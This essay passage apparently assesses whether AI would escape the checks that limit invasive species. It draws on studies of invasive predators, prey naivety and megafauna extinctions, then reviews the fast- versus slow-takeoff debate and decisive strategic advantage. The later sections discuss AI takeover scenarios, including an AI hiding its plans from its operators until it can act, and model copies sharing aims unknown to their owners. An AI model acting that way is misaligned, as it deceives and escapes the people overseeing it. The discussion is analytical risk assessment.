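The snakes' effects extended beyond their prey to trees. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* reports that birds disperse the seeds of around 70% of native tree species in the main type of undisturbed forest on Guam and neighbouring islands. Researchers quoted in Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* calculate that the loss of birds has cut the number of new seedlings of two tree species by 61 to 92%.

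People are now a partial check on the snake, which they have controlled in some places since the early 1990s. *Recent recovery and expansion of Guam's locally endangered Sali (Micronesian Starling)* describes how the starling has begun to recover even though the snake is still there. Control began more than forty years after the snake arrived, too late for most of the birds.

### Levels of naivety

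Prey can fail against a new predator in several ways. The ecologists Peter Banks and Chris Dickman distinguish three levels, which Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015) use in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*:

- At level 1, the prey does not recognise the predator as dangerous.
- At level 2, it recognises the danger but responds in the wrong way, for example by freezing when the predator hunts by smell.
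- At level 3, it responds in the right way and the predator catches it anyway.

Biologists often use the word only for the failure to recognise a predator. But the distinction matters for AI because experience and warnings can teach people to recognise a danger and respond sensibly, while they may do little for people who already understand the danger and are outmatched.

One reason prey fail to recognise introduced predators is that the predators' scent is unfamiliar. In *Novel predators emit novel cues*, Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017) analysed urine, droppings and bedding from seven predators found in Australia. The country's native mammals evolved with marsupial hunters such as quolls and Tasmanian devils, whose scents contained different mixtures of chemicals from those of dogs, foxes and cats. No single chemical seemed to identify an animal as a meat-eater.

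Papacostas and Freestone (2019), in *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, measured how much more often prey are eaten when they fail to respond to an unfamiliar predator. They put clams in tanks with caged crabs and recorded how deep the clams burrowed. Clams burrowed deepest near the native blue crab. Near the Asian shore crab, which had reached New Jersey only 25 to 30 years earlier, they burrowed no deeper than with no crab. When the researchers let shore crabs hunt, the crabs ate twice as many clams at this shallow depth as at the depth clams choose near blue crabs.

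The shore crab was also naive. It kept moving when it could smell an adult blue crab, while native crabs and the longer-established green crab mostly stayed still. In a field test, the researchers tethered crabs of all three kinds for 24 hours. Predators ate every shore crab but only one green crab and one young blue crab. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 11 crabs and a tethered crab cannot run away. Still, a newcomer may also be unprepared for the residents, a possibility the five-step argument leaves out.

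### Introduced and native predators compared

Salo, Korpimäki and colleagues (2007) tested whether introduced predators generally harm prey more than native ones do, which Guam alone cannot show. Their paper, *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations*, pooled 80 field experiments in which researchers had changed the number of predatory mammals or birds and measured the effect on their vertebrate prey. Introduced predators had twice the effect of native ones.

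Most of that difference came from mainland Australia. Salo explains in her thesis that there were few experiments on introduced predators elsewhere, and none on any other mainland. Australia was isolated for so long that it resembles a very large island, and its marsupials had not faced placental hunters, the group that includes foxes and cats, until people brought them. Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas have exchanged animals many times, so prey there may already know most types of predator. I wouldn't apply the factor of two to a new setting, because it is an average over a sample dominated by an extreme case.

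Most other comparisons have found similar results. Paolucci (2013) pooled studies of predators and plant-eaters from around the world, on land and in water, and found that introduced species had more negative and fewer positive effects on native populations than native ones did. A review of British evidence, *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*, found some support for this difference but described the result as inconclusive. Shellfish change their bodies or behaviour in response to predators, and *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues* reports that their average response to introduced predators was about a quarter as strong as their response to native ones.

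Extinction is rarer than suppression, but *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links introduced mammalian predators to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. That is 58% of all recent extinctions in those groups, and it leaves out the Guam snake, which is not a mammal. Rodents contributed to 75 of the extinctions and cats to 63, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*. Hunting or habitat loss may also have weakened these species, so the predators did not necessarily act alone. Most of the affected species lived on islands.

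*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive native species extinct. If AI is an invader that competes for our niche, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, then judging by the record of animals and plants, humans are more likely to end up with a diminished role than to go extinct.

### Enemies left behind

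An introduced species gains from the naivety of its prey, and it may also gain by leaving its own enemies behind, which ecologists call enemy release. If only a few animals make the journey, they may carry few of the parasites that infect their species at home. A parasite that does arrive can still die out if it needs another host that is missing in the new place. Moseby and colleagues add that introduced predators may escape larger predators and competitors, which is one reason they can become so numerous.

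In 2003 Mark Torchin and colleagues measured the loss of parasites by comparing 26 animal species in their native and new ranges. A typical species had 16 kinds of parasite in its native range. Only about three of these came with it to the new range, where it picked up about four more, leaving it with fewer than half the original number.

Those four new parasites show that the release is partial, and it may not last. *Invaded Invaders* describes a tapeworm that now infects Guam's snakes and completes its life cycle on the island using only introduced hosts. Predators can return too. American mink have spread through the islands off south-western Finland, where they eat birds, voles and frogs. Salo fitted mink with radio collars and found that females swam less between islands when sea eagles, which prey on them, were nesting nearby. She had too few males to draw a conclusion about them.

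Enemy release explains why a species that was once under control can suddenly thrive after leaving its natural enemies behind. An AI would never have had such enemies, so nobody could bring one from its native range to control it, as people have done for some introduced pests.

### How often introductions do harm

The best-known estimate of how many introductions go badly is the tens rule, put forward by the British ecologist Mark Williamson. Under this rule, about one in ten imported species turns up in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest, so a thousand imports would produce one pest. Williamson allowed each "ten" to mean anything from 5 to 20%, which means that producing one pest could take anywhere from 125 to 8,000 imports.

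Later counts have found higher rates than the tens rule predicts, especially for vertebrates. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer examined the fish, mammals and birds that people had carried between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. That is about one in four, compared with the one in a hundred that the rule predicts. Jeschke and Petr Pyšek have since proposed replacing the rule's 10% figures with 50% for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms.

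An introduced species can spread without doing harm. A 2023 assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 established introduced species and found evidence of harm for about 3,500 of them. That share is slightly below the one in ten predicted by the last stage of Williamson's rule, but researchers have never checked many of the other species for harm.

The rates for mammals and birds seem a better guide than the low rates to whether AI will establish itself, though they are a much weaker guide to whether it will do harm. The low rates include many seeds and insects that arrived by accident and died. People usually released mammals and birds on purpose, often in large numbers, and tried again if a release failed. Developers also look after their AI systems and replace the ones that do badly.

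In *Models of Ecological Fitting*, Arthur, Nicholson and Wilkinson (2026) study why invasions fail. In their mathematical model, all species share limited space, and a newcomer can grow only if the residents benefit it enough to outweigh the crowding. Communities with more individuals and more species are harder to invade. Most invasions fail, and the next most common outcome is the collapse of the whole community. I would not read much into those collapses, because no species in the model can live alone, so they can easily all die out together.

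Their real-world example, Ascension Island, is more awkward for the argument. This volcano in the South Atlantic had about 25 native plant species when people first described it. The British Admiralty brought in many more from the mid-nineteenth century, and at least 280 introduced species now grow there, some of them in a forest on the island's mountain. These plants came from different places and share almost no evolutionary history, yet they limit one another well enough to live together. Competition for space and water can apparently be a check without slow arrival or shared history, contrary to step 2, at least when many newcomers arrive at about the same time and none is far ahead.

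### Prey that had met something similar

If shared history matters, prey that already know a similar predator should cope better with a new one. Black rats and Australian skinks offer a test. The rats arrived with European settlers from 1788 onwards, but related native rats had lived in Australia for over a million years. Smith, Dickman and Banks (2017), in *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, trapped and removed black rats from four woodland sites in Sydney for 18 months and left four others alone. They then compared the effect on a common garden skink with the ranges that Salo and colleagues had found for other predators:

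| | Effect on prey numbers |
|---|---|
| Native predators, typical range | 0.40 to 0.91 |
| Black rats on the garden skink | 0.92 |
| Introduced predators, typical range | 1.22 to 3.05 |

The rats had about the effect expected of a strong native predator. In New Zealand, where reptiles evolved without mammalian predators, the numbers of a similar-sized skink rose thirtyfold after people controlled the rats. Smith and colleagues conclude that an introduced species does not necessarily have the effects typical of one. However, with only eight sites, the difference in skink numbers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

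In *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, Gérard, Jourdan and colleagues (2016) tested how lizards in New Caledonia responded to the smells of predators and competitors, including some that had not yet arrived there. Each lizard chose between two tiles to hide under, one of which smelled of another animal. Skinks avoided the smell of cats, which have lived there since the nineteenth century, but did not clearly avoid the smell of the mongoose, a mammalian predator they had never met. They also avoided the smell of the cane toad, which they had never met either, but not that of a frog that had competed with them for generations. Geckos avoided none of the smells, not even that of cats. Experience with cats evidently did not prepare these lizards for the mongoose, and the skinks' experience with the frog is unlikely to explain why they avoided the toad.

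### How checks return

In Australia, people restored a check on the European rabbit population by introducing a disease. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits in Victoria, and within about fifty years their descendants had occupied most of the suitable habitat. Fences, poison and shooting did not stop them. In 1950 Australian scientists released myxoma virus, which mosquitoes carry from rabbit to rabbit. In its original host, a South American forest rabbit, the virus causes little more than a lump in the skin. The strain released in Australia killed about 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected. By a common estimate, rabbit numbers fell from 600 million to 100 million in two years.

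The virus and the rabbits then both evolved. Within a few years, strains that killed 70 to 95% of infected rabbits had become more common than the original. The virologist Frank Fenner argued that mosquitoes had more time to spread the milder strains, because rabbits infected with them stayed alive and infectious for longer, while the original strain killed rabbits in less than two weeks. The rabbits meanwhile became more resistant. Fenner and Ian Marshall caught young rabbits at Lake Urana in New South Wales after successive epidemics and infected them with the same moderately deadly strain each time. It killed about 90% of rabbits with no history of the disease but only 26% of those caught after seven epidemics, which took about seven years, or roughly seven rabbit generations.

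The virus at first became milder, but by the 1990s some wild strains were again killing nearly all the laboratory rabbits that researchers infected with them, apparently because the virus had evolved to overcome wild rabbits' resistance. Rabbit numbers recovered a great deal but did not return to their old peak.

For the rabbits, the virus was the sudden newcomer. They survived it because there were so many of them. If all 600 million had caught the original strain, 0.2%, or more than a million, would still have lived. Later genetic studies found that much of the resistance came from variants already present before the virus arrived. Guam's birds were far fewer and had no comparable protective variants in time. Evolutionary rescue is also a low standard, since the rabbits survived as a species even though most of those alive in 1950 died.

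Learning to recognise a predator can take much longer. Dingoes, close relatives of domestic dogs, reached mainland Australia about 4,000 years ago. In *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, Carthey and Banks (2012) asked Sydney residents about the holes that bandicoots, small native marsupials, dig in lawns at night. Among 185 usable replies from homes with dogs, cats or no pets, people with dogs reported fewer holes than people without pets, although most of the dogs slept indoors. Cats, which reached Australia only about 200 years ago, made no difference. Bandicoots breed within their first year and live for only a few years, so 4,000 years is probably at least 2,000 generations and 200 years at least 100.

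Dingoes never reached Tasmania, so if experience with dingoes explained the result in Sydney, Tasmanian bandicoots should ignore dogs. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* (Frank, Carthey and Banks, 2016) found that they did. Frank and colleagues asked 548 people in and around Hobart about sightings of bandicoots and their droppings. They did not ask about holes, which residents might have confused with those of other animals, but holes were the only measure that had shown a difference in Sydney. Sightings were the only measure common to both surveys, and in both cities residents with dogs saw bandicoots as often as residents without dogs, so the Hobart result is weaker support for the dingo explanation than it seems.

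Salo notes that prey may also regain their wariness within a single generation if their ancestors knew the predator. Moseby and colleagues want conservationists to expose endangered animals to small, controlled numbers of cats or foxes, so that the survivors learn and the least wary do not breed. In fenced reserves, by contrast, animals that never meet a predator can lose their wariness. Controlled exposure works only if the animals can survive most of the early encounters. Moseby and colleagues also cite an Australian project in which individual cats ruined a large reintroduction of native mammals. They report that there may be no safe number of introduced predators for kangaroos and their relatives.

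In these studies, a lost check took from one generation to more than a thousand to return, depending mostly on whether the prey already had useful traits or inherited wariness. People are probably nearer the fast end of this range, but they have no ancestral experience of AI to draw on.

### Failures and victims missing from the record

Nearly everything ecologists know about introductions comes from the ones that succeeded. They may spend decades studying a snake that wipes out an island's birds, but they never learn of one that escapes from a crate and dies. Arthur and colleagues call this an unavoidable sampling bias, and mention that many species introduced to Ascension's mountain never established themselves. The same bias affects field experiments. Researchers mostly remove introduced predators already considered a problem, and Salo found that scientists cite predator experiments more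 often when the results are positive.

A less obvious bias works in the opposite direction. Experiments need surviving prey, and the most naive species are often gone before anyone can study them. The skink that Smith and colleagues studied is common in Sydney gardens, so it was likely to be a species that copes with rats. Cats wiped out the Stephens Island wren, a flightless bird from New Zealand, within a few years in the 1890s, so it could not have been in Salo and colleagues' sample.

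## The fossil record of species that reshaped the world

Fossils record some of the extinctions that happened before field ecologists could study them. They also allow a direct test of the argument's first step, that checks from other species limited what any one evolved species could do. Our own species is the most obvious exception. As people spread across the world over the past 60,000 years or so, most of the largest land animals died out, including mammoths, ground sloths as big as elephants and marsupials as big as rhinos. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Few small animals, plants or sea creatures died out in the same period. No other extinction of the past 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

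### Where the large animals died

If shared history protects prey, the animals that had lived longest with humans and their relatives should have fared best. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*. They studied 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms that disappeared, worldwide or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They divided the mainland into 229 regions, each a country or part of one, and estimated the share of large mammals each had lost. They then grouped the regions by which human relatives, if any, had lived there before modern humans.

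| Continent | Human relatives before modern humans | Large mammal species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Yes, from the beginning | 18 |
| Asia | Yes, in most areas | 38 |
| Europe | Yes, in most areas | 19 |
| Australasia | None | 26 |
| North America | None | 43 |
| South America | None | 62 |

The counts add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from more than one continent. Percentages allow a fairer comparison, since some continents had more species to lose. No region of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammals. In Australia and the Americas, nearly every region lost over 30%, and Uruguay lost 78%. Losses in Europe and Asia varied widely but mostly fell in between.

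Sandom and colleagues tested climate as the rival explanation. For each region they measured how much temperature and rainfall had changed since the coldest part of the last ice age, and how fast animals would have had to move to stay in the same climate. The best climate model explained 20% of the variation between regions, while the grouping by human history explained 64%. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar changes in climate but opposite outcomes. The grouping also fitted the losses better than the date when modern humans arrived did, which suggests that earlier contact with human relatives made a difference.

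The 229 regions are not independent tests, though. Sandom and colleagues allowed for neighbouring regions sharing species, but almost all of the worst-hit regions lie on just three continents. If those continents had some other weakness in common, researchers using this method could easily mistake it for a lack of shared history.

### People or climate

The timing of the extinctions also suggests that people caused them. Most losses in Australia and New Guinea came between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moas, survived until about 600 years ago. A global change in climate is unlikely to have hit these places so many thousands of years apart. People did reach them at different times, and Svenning and colleagues report that where no earlier human species had lived, well-dated extinctions always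 happened around or after the time modern humans arrived.

Earlier ice ages also count against the climate explanation. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many swings between cold and warm, some more severe than the latest. They vanished from both continents only after modern humans arrived.

DNA from living animals gives similar results. A population's past size affects how much its members' DNA varies today, and *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) used this to estimate the past numbers of 139 large species that survived. Steep declines began on every inhabited continent between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago. A model fitted to earlier climate and animal numbers made good predictions for the period from 100,000 to 75,000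 years ago. After that its predictions got steadily worse, because the animals became much rarer than it predicted from the climate. The best of the 32 models in the study used human arrival and no climate data. However, the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning co-wrote all three of these studies, so they are not fully independent.

The main recent study on the other side, by Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), is *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a guide to how many people and large animals were alive in North America between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Because the dates are uncertain, they generated many possible histories consistent with them and looked for correlations across all of them. Large animals became rarer when the climate cooled, while changes in human numbers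 made no detectable difference.

Stewart and colleagues took their data from *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018), which had used an older method and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Whether extinctions are linked to hunting or climate evidently depends a good deal on how researchers handle uncertain dates. In 2022 Pelton and colleagues objected that no accurate measure of population exists for those years, and Stewart and colleagues replied. If the human counts are very rough, errors in them could hide a real effect of hunting. A link with cooling also does not explain why the same kinds of animals had survived earlier, colder periods.

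Many archaeologists doubt the hunting explanation because they find so few signs of hunting. North America lost 37 genera (groups of closely related species) of large mammals. In *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, Nagaoka, Rick and Wolverton (2018) report direct evidence of human contact with only five of them, at no more than 26 sites. They add that many of the earliest Americans lived mainly on small game, fish and other plentiful foods.

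Even a small number of hunters could have wiped out very large animals, because such animals breed slowly. Suppose a population of a million mammoths can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters kill 6% a year. The population then shrinks by about 1% a year and falls below a thousand in roughly 700 years. The same hunting would barely affect rabbits, which breed much faster. Hunters could keep killing the same share of a shrinking herd only if they had other food, so a varied diet may have made them more dangerous, just as a supply of rabbits made the cats on Macquarie Island more dangerous.

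This arithmetic doesn't explain the missing kill sites. In the example, hunters cause a large share of mammoth deaths, so archaeologists can reasonably ask why they haven't found more kill sites. Svenning and colleagues answer that few would have survived. Nagaoka and colleagues reply that plenty of remains from the same period did survive, and that more than 95% of the sites containing them show no sign of people.

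There is even less evidence from Australia. Svenning and colleagues know of no kill sites there, and *Australia's First Peoples* finds that one of the few possible signs of butchery, a cut in a well-known kangaroo bone, was probably made after the bone had fossilised, perhaps by someone collecting fossils. *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* suggests that a handful of well-dated fossils could shift the Australian debate in either direction.

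People are the best explanation for the worldwide pattern, though the causes of many individual extinctions are still unsettled. Climate may well have contributed, especially in Europe and Asia. The argument's first step requires only that most of the animals would have survived without us. Cardini (2025) points out in *Destructive by nature* that human influence would still be decisive if it only tipped the balance while the climate was changing.

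### Why Africa kept its giants

Africa still has elephants, rhinos, hippos and giraffes. The usual explanation is coevolution. Human ancestors in Africa were poor hunters at first and improved over some two million years, so the animals around them had time to adapt. The first humans that American animals met were already expert hunters. If this explanation is right, it supports the argument's second step, that checks depend on slow arrival and shared history.

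Nobody has shown how African animals adapted to human hunters. Svenning and colleagues offer only a parallel with animals that people hunt today, some of which have become smaller and breed more. Wariness might have mattered more, but it would not show in fossils. Nagaoka and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether American animals were naive about human hunters. Unlike the birds of remote islands, these animals had lived among many large predators.

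Nagaoka and colleagues also examined how the idea spread. The geoscientist Paul Martin proposed in the 1960s that hunters had wiped out North America's large mammals, and later extended the theory to the whole world. Among articles citing two of his 1984 publications, about a third of those in ecology used them as evidence that people had killed off the animals, compared with 7% of those in archaeology. Most of the archaeologists cited them to show that the cause was disputed. Some ecologists then treated the animals' naivety as an established fact. The coevolution explanation may still be right, but the number of papers that repeat it is a poor guide to its strength.

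Africa may also have lost fewer giant species later because the vulnerable ones had already died out. Giant tortoises fit this pattern. The largest disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Europe and Asia, much later from Australia and the Americas, and in many cases last from islands. That is roughly the order in which humans and their relatives arrived. If our ancestors caused the early losses, their slow rise among coevolving species spread the damage over a longer time but did not prevent it.

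*Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* reports that the variety of ecological roles among East Africa's carnivores has fallen by more than 99% since the Pliocene, which ended 2.6 million years ago. The number of carnivore species fell as our ancestors' brains grew. But any two things that change steadily in one direction for millions of years will be correlated, so it is uncertain whether our ancestors caused the decline.

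For plant-eaters, the evidence favours climate as the cause. *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse* (Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues, 2026) modelled the history of 396 species of African hoofed mammals and elephants over 23 million years. The largest species began to decline around four million years ago, before any human relative could hunt them, and their decline followed the drying of the continent. New giants rarely evolved to replace those lost, though giants died out no faster than small species. In the driest conditions, species under 45 kilograms gave rise to new ones 2.2 times as fast as species over a tonne.

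Parasites and diseases that had evolved alongside human ancestors may also have kept human numbers down in Africa, and migrants would have benefited from escaping them (enemy release). This explanation would fit the argument rather well, because the check would have acted directly on the dangerous species. Svenning and colleagues mention it only as a possible contributor.

Whatever protected African animals did not protect them fully. Bergman and colleagues found that the surviving African species also declined steeply, at about the same time as species elsewhere. A check can prevent extinction and still allow one species to greatly reduce the populations of others.

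A lack of shared history was not always disastrous. When early humans reached Europe and Asia about two million years ago, the animals there had never met anything like them. *No evidence that hominin dispersal across Eurasia was part of a wider turnover in mammals* (Sun, de la Torre and Bibi, 2026) compares fossil communities from the past ten million years and finds no major change in the mix of body sizes, diets and ways of moving after humans arrived. The comparison is coarse and could miss the loss of a few species, but losses on the American scale should have stood out. Naivety seems to have done these animals little harm until humans became much more capable.

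### How bacteria changed the air

Species other than humans have also transformed the planet. Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water, which gives them electrons for making food and releases oxygen as waste. Older kinds of photosynthesis needed hydrogen, iron or sulphur compounds, which were much scarcer than water. Cyanobacteria could therefore live almost anywhere with light, water and a few nutrients. None of this required foresight, and the oxygen was of no use to the microbes that first produced it.

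Geologists date the first lasting build-up of oxygen in the air to between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago. Their best evidence is a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only when the air contains almost no oxygen and disappears from rocks of about this age. They are much less sure when cyanobacteria first made oxygen. Some estimates put it more than three billion years ago and others only shortly before the build-up, so the delay could have lasted anywhere from a geologically short time to over half a billion years. For a long time, iron and volcanic gases probably used up much of the oxygen. Even after the build-up, levels stayed far below today's for more than a billion years.

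The rise of oxygen plausibly caused a mass extinction, as popular accounts often say, because oxygen is poisonous to microbes that have no defence against it. But microbes from that time left few fossils that specialists can identify to species, so nobody can count how many species disappeared. Many of their relatives that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep water and the guts of animals. The new oxygen may also have helped to bring on severe ice ages by destroying methane, which had been keeping the Earth warm, but the timing is uncertain.

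This case is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow arrival keeps a species in check, because other life had millions of years to respond and still did not stop the change. It also suggests that limiting how far something spreads does not always limit its effects. Nutrient shortages probably kept cyanobacteria from multiplying out of control, but their waste kept accumulating.

The long delay did give other organisms time to adapt. Some evolved ways to neutralise oxygen, and others evolved ways to use it, which lets a cell extract more than ten times as much energy from sugar. Animals descend from organisms that used oxygen. The old ecosystems were still lost, but the slow pace of change probably helped more of their organisms survive.

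### An exception or a precedent

Cyanobacteria and humans both transformed the planet, and land plants may have too, since they drew large amounts of carbon dioxide out of the air several hundred million years ago. The argument's first step is therefore false as a rule without exceptions, but it is still true that very few of the many millions of species that have lived did anything comparable.

A critic of the argument could reply that AI would not be the first exception to evolution's checks, which had already failed before anyone built a computer. The contrast between a balanced past and an uncontrolled future is therefore too neat. This seems right as history, but it is not very comforting, because we would be in the position that other animals were in when humans were the exception, and most of the large ones fared badly.

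Supporters of this argument cite humans as the precedent. Harari argues that humans rose too fast for ecosystems to adjust. The likely reason is culture. A hunter can learn from a neighbour how to make a better spear, whereas a sloth that copes better with spears can pass on the advantage only through its offspring. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares rates of change in the archaeological record with rates of biological change. Both look faster when measured over shorter periods, but culture still changes significantly faster after a correction for this effect.

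Culture would also explain why the damage came so late. Svenning and colleagues note that earlier human species could kill large animals too, but only modern humans, with denser populations and more developed cultures, caused severe losses across whole continents. Sheer numbers were not the reason, since the world's population may have been only about half that of London today, according to estimates cited by Cardini.

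Speed is not a complete explanation, however. Sites where people killed large animals in South America span about 10,000 years. If a large animal's generation lasted 20 years, that is 500 generations, whereas Australian rabbits became much more resistant to myxoma virus in about seven generations. Several things may have kept the larger animals from adapting. Their populations were small, so few individuals would have carried a useful variant. The hunters also kept improving. And there may have been no defence against spears and fire that a ground sloth could have evolved in a realistic amount of time.

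If so, a slower arrival of AI would help only if people used the time to develop a defence that works. But people can respond through culture, whereas sloths could adapt only through genetic change, so the extinctions can't be used to predict how people would fare against something that changes faster than culture.

### No guarantee for any one species

Ecological checks do not guarantee the survival of any particular species. By the usual estimate, more than 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and humans did not cause nearly all of those extinctions. The African giants that Cantalapiedra and colleagues studied had evolved among competitors and predators for millions of years, but whole families still died out, including the chalicotheres, relatives of horses and rhinos that had claws instead of hooves.

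The same predation or competition that limits one species can drive another extinct. When one kind of gazelle becomes faster, lions may hunt a slower kind instead. A grazer that digests tough grass better can leave too little food for neighbouring species. Most of the time, these pressures kept any one species from taking over, even as species came and went.

People who worry about AI usually want humans in particular to survive and to keep some say over their future. Even if several AIs held one another in check for centuries, humans could still be among the species that went extinct.

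## Models of one powerful AI among rivals

The argument's fourth step is that a powerful AI would have no equal. Past extinctions show what happened when a newcomer had no equal, but not whether an AI would have one. The leading AI companies are now only months apart, so the step can hold only if a small lead can grow into an overwhelming one. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have modelled how that might happen and how a dominant AI would then treat people.

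### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many inventions over decades. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years.

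Yudkowsky's main reason is that designing AI is a task for intelligence. An AI that does it better than people can build a better successor, which can build a better one still. He imagines chip designers who think a million times faster than we do. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as fits between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in under 21 hours. He doubts that they would still need the year and a half that human designers took to produce the next generation of hardware.

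The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to rivals in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the chapter in *Superintelligence 7*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A rival six months behind has almost the same technology as the leader if takeoff lasts thirty years, but if takeoff lasts a week, the leader may finish before the rival has begun. If progress keeps accelerating, even a rival whose takeoff has begun could be far behind when the leader becomes superintelligent.

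The winner could then set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world and can solve its major coordination problems. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* allows for a world democracy whose members pursue very different goals, or a machine that guarantees security and that people barely notice, so the term does not imply tyranny.

A leader might also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Its Baruch Plan would have put nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to press its advantage. People tend to avoid gambles that might destroy them, however large the prize, but an AI might not be so cautious.

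### The case that weaker systems come first

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, argues that machines could become much cleverer than people, and the whole economy could speed up, without any one AI taking over. The fast-takeoff story also assumes that a small team and its AI become better than the rest of the world combined, including other AI teams, at inventing things or stealing them. Without such a lead, Hanson argues, the restraints we already use on organisations could work on AIs. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep most firms and governments largely under control, even though they are far more powerful than any individual.

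Comparing powerful AIs to firms and governments leaves out one restraint that AIs may lack. Firms and governments consist of people, who can resign, talk to a journalist or refuse an order. A thousand copies of one AI might all go along with a plan that many of a thousand employees would resist.

In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson adds that three things are each rare: very sudden technical advances, technologies that improve abilities of all kinds, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But they may not be independent. One reader of the essay pointed out that an AI that could improve itself might bring broad ability and sudden progress together.

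In a reply to Bostrom that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thinks a technology would usually spread long before then, because it is more useful the more widely people deploy it, so a small group does better by selling or leasing it. The required gain shrinks as budgets grow, so his number is now out of date. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same size.

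An actor can also win without producing more than everyone else. Readers of Grace's summary brought up Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others answered that European diseases killed many defenders and that many local rebels joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a world war and ending up in charge. Rivalry among the residents would then help the newcomer, as it did when *Salmonella* weakened *E. coli* in Muzafar and colleagues' experiment.

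Grace argues that if a company sells one model to thousands of customers, each copy works for a different owner, so the copies together could outperform all of humanity without giving any one actor a decisive advantage. Most technologies have spread this way, but dispersed ownership offers little protection if the copies share an aim that their owners do not know about.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

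In 2018 Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff: world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so growth would have to rise from about 3% a year to an average of 19% for four years before it reached 100%. Christiano reasoned that someone would build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that this version would already be useful enough to change the economy. Other developers would then have time to catch up, and governments would have time to react. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

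Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through this case claim by claim. Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A reactor in which each neutron produces 0.999 more is almost identical to one in which each produces 1.001, but after 10,000 rounds the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

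He gives other reasons why useful precursors might not show up in the economy. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology worked. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting.

Much of the exchange is about chimpanzees. Chimps and humans have similar brains, but only humans build spacecraft, so Yudkowsky concludes that a small change in design can bring an enormous leap in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or technology, so a large improvement could lie unused. He expects AI developers to find such improvements early because they are always trying to make their systems useful. Yudkowsky replies that the leap still shows what kinds of mind are possible. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how often developers looking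 for such leaps would miss one until it was large enough to be decisive.

Current growth figures cannot settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because both would predict ordinary growth today. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until an AI suddenly ends both the trend and humanity, while Christiano expects growth to accelerate later.

### What a lead is worth

Two quantities make the disagreement easier to pin down. Lead time is how many months the second-best developer needs to reach the leader's present ability. Doubling time is how long a chosen measure of AI ability takes to double. If the second developer follows the same path as the first, only later, the leader's ability is greater by a factor of

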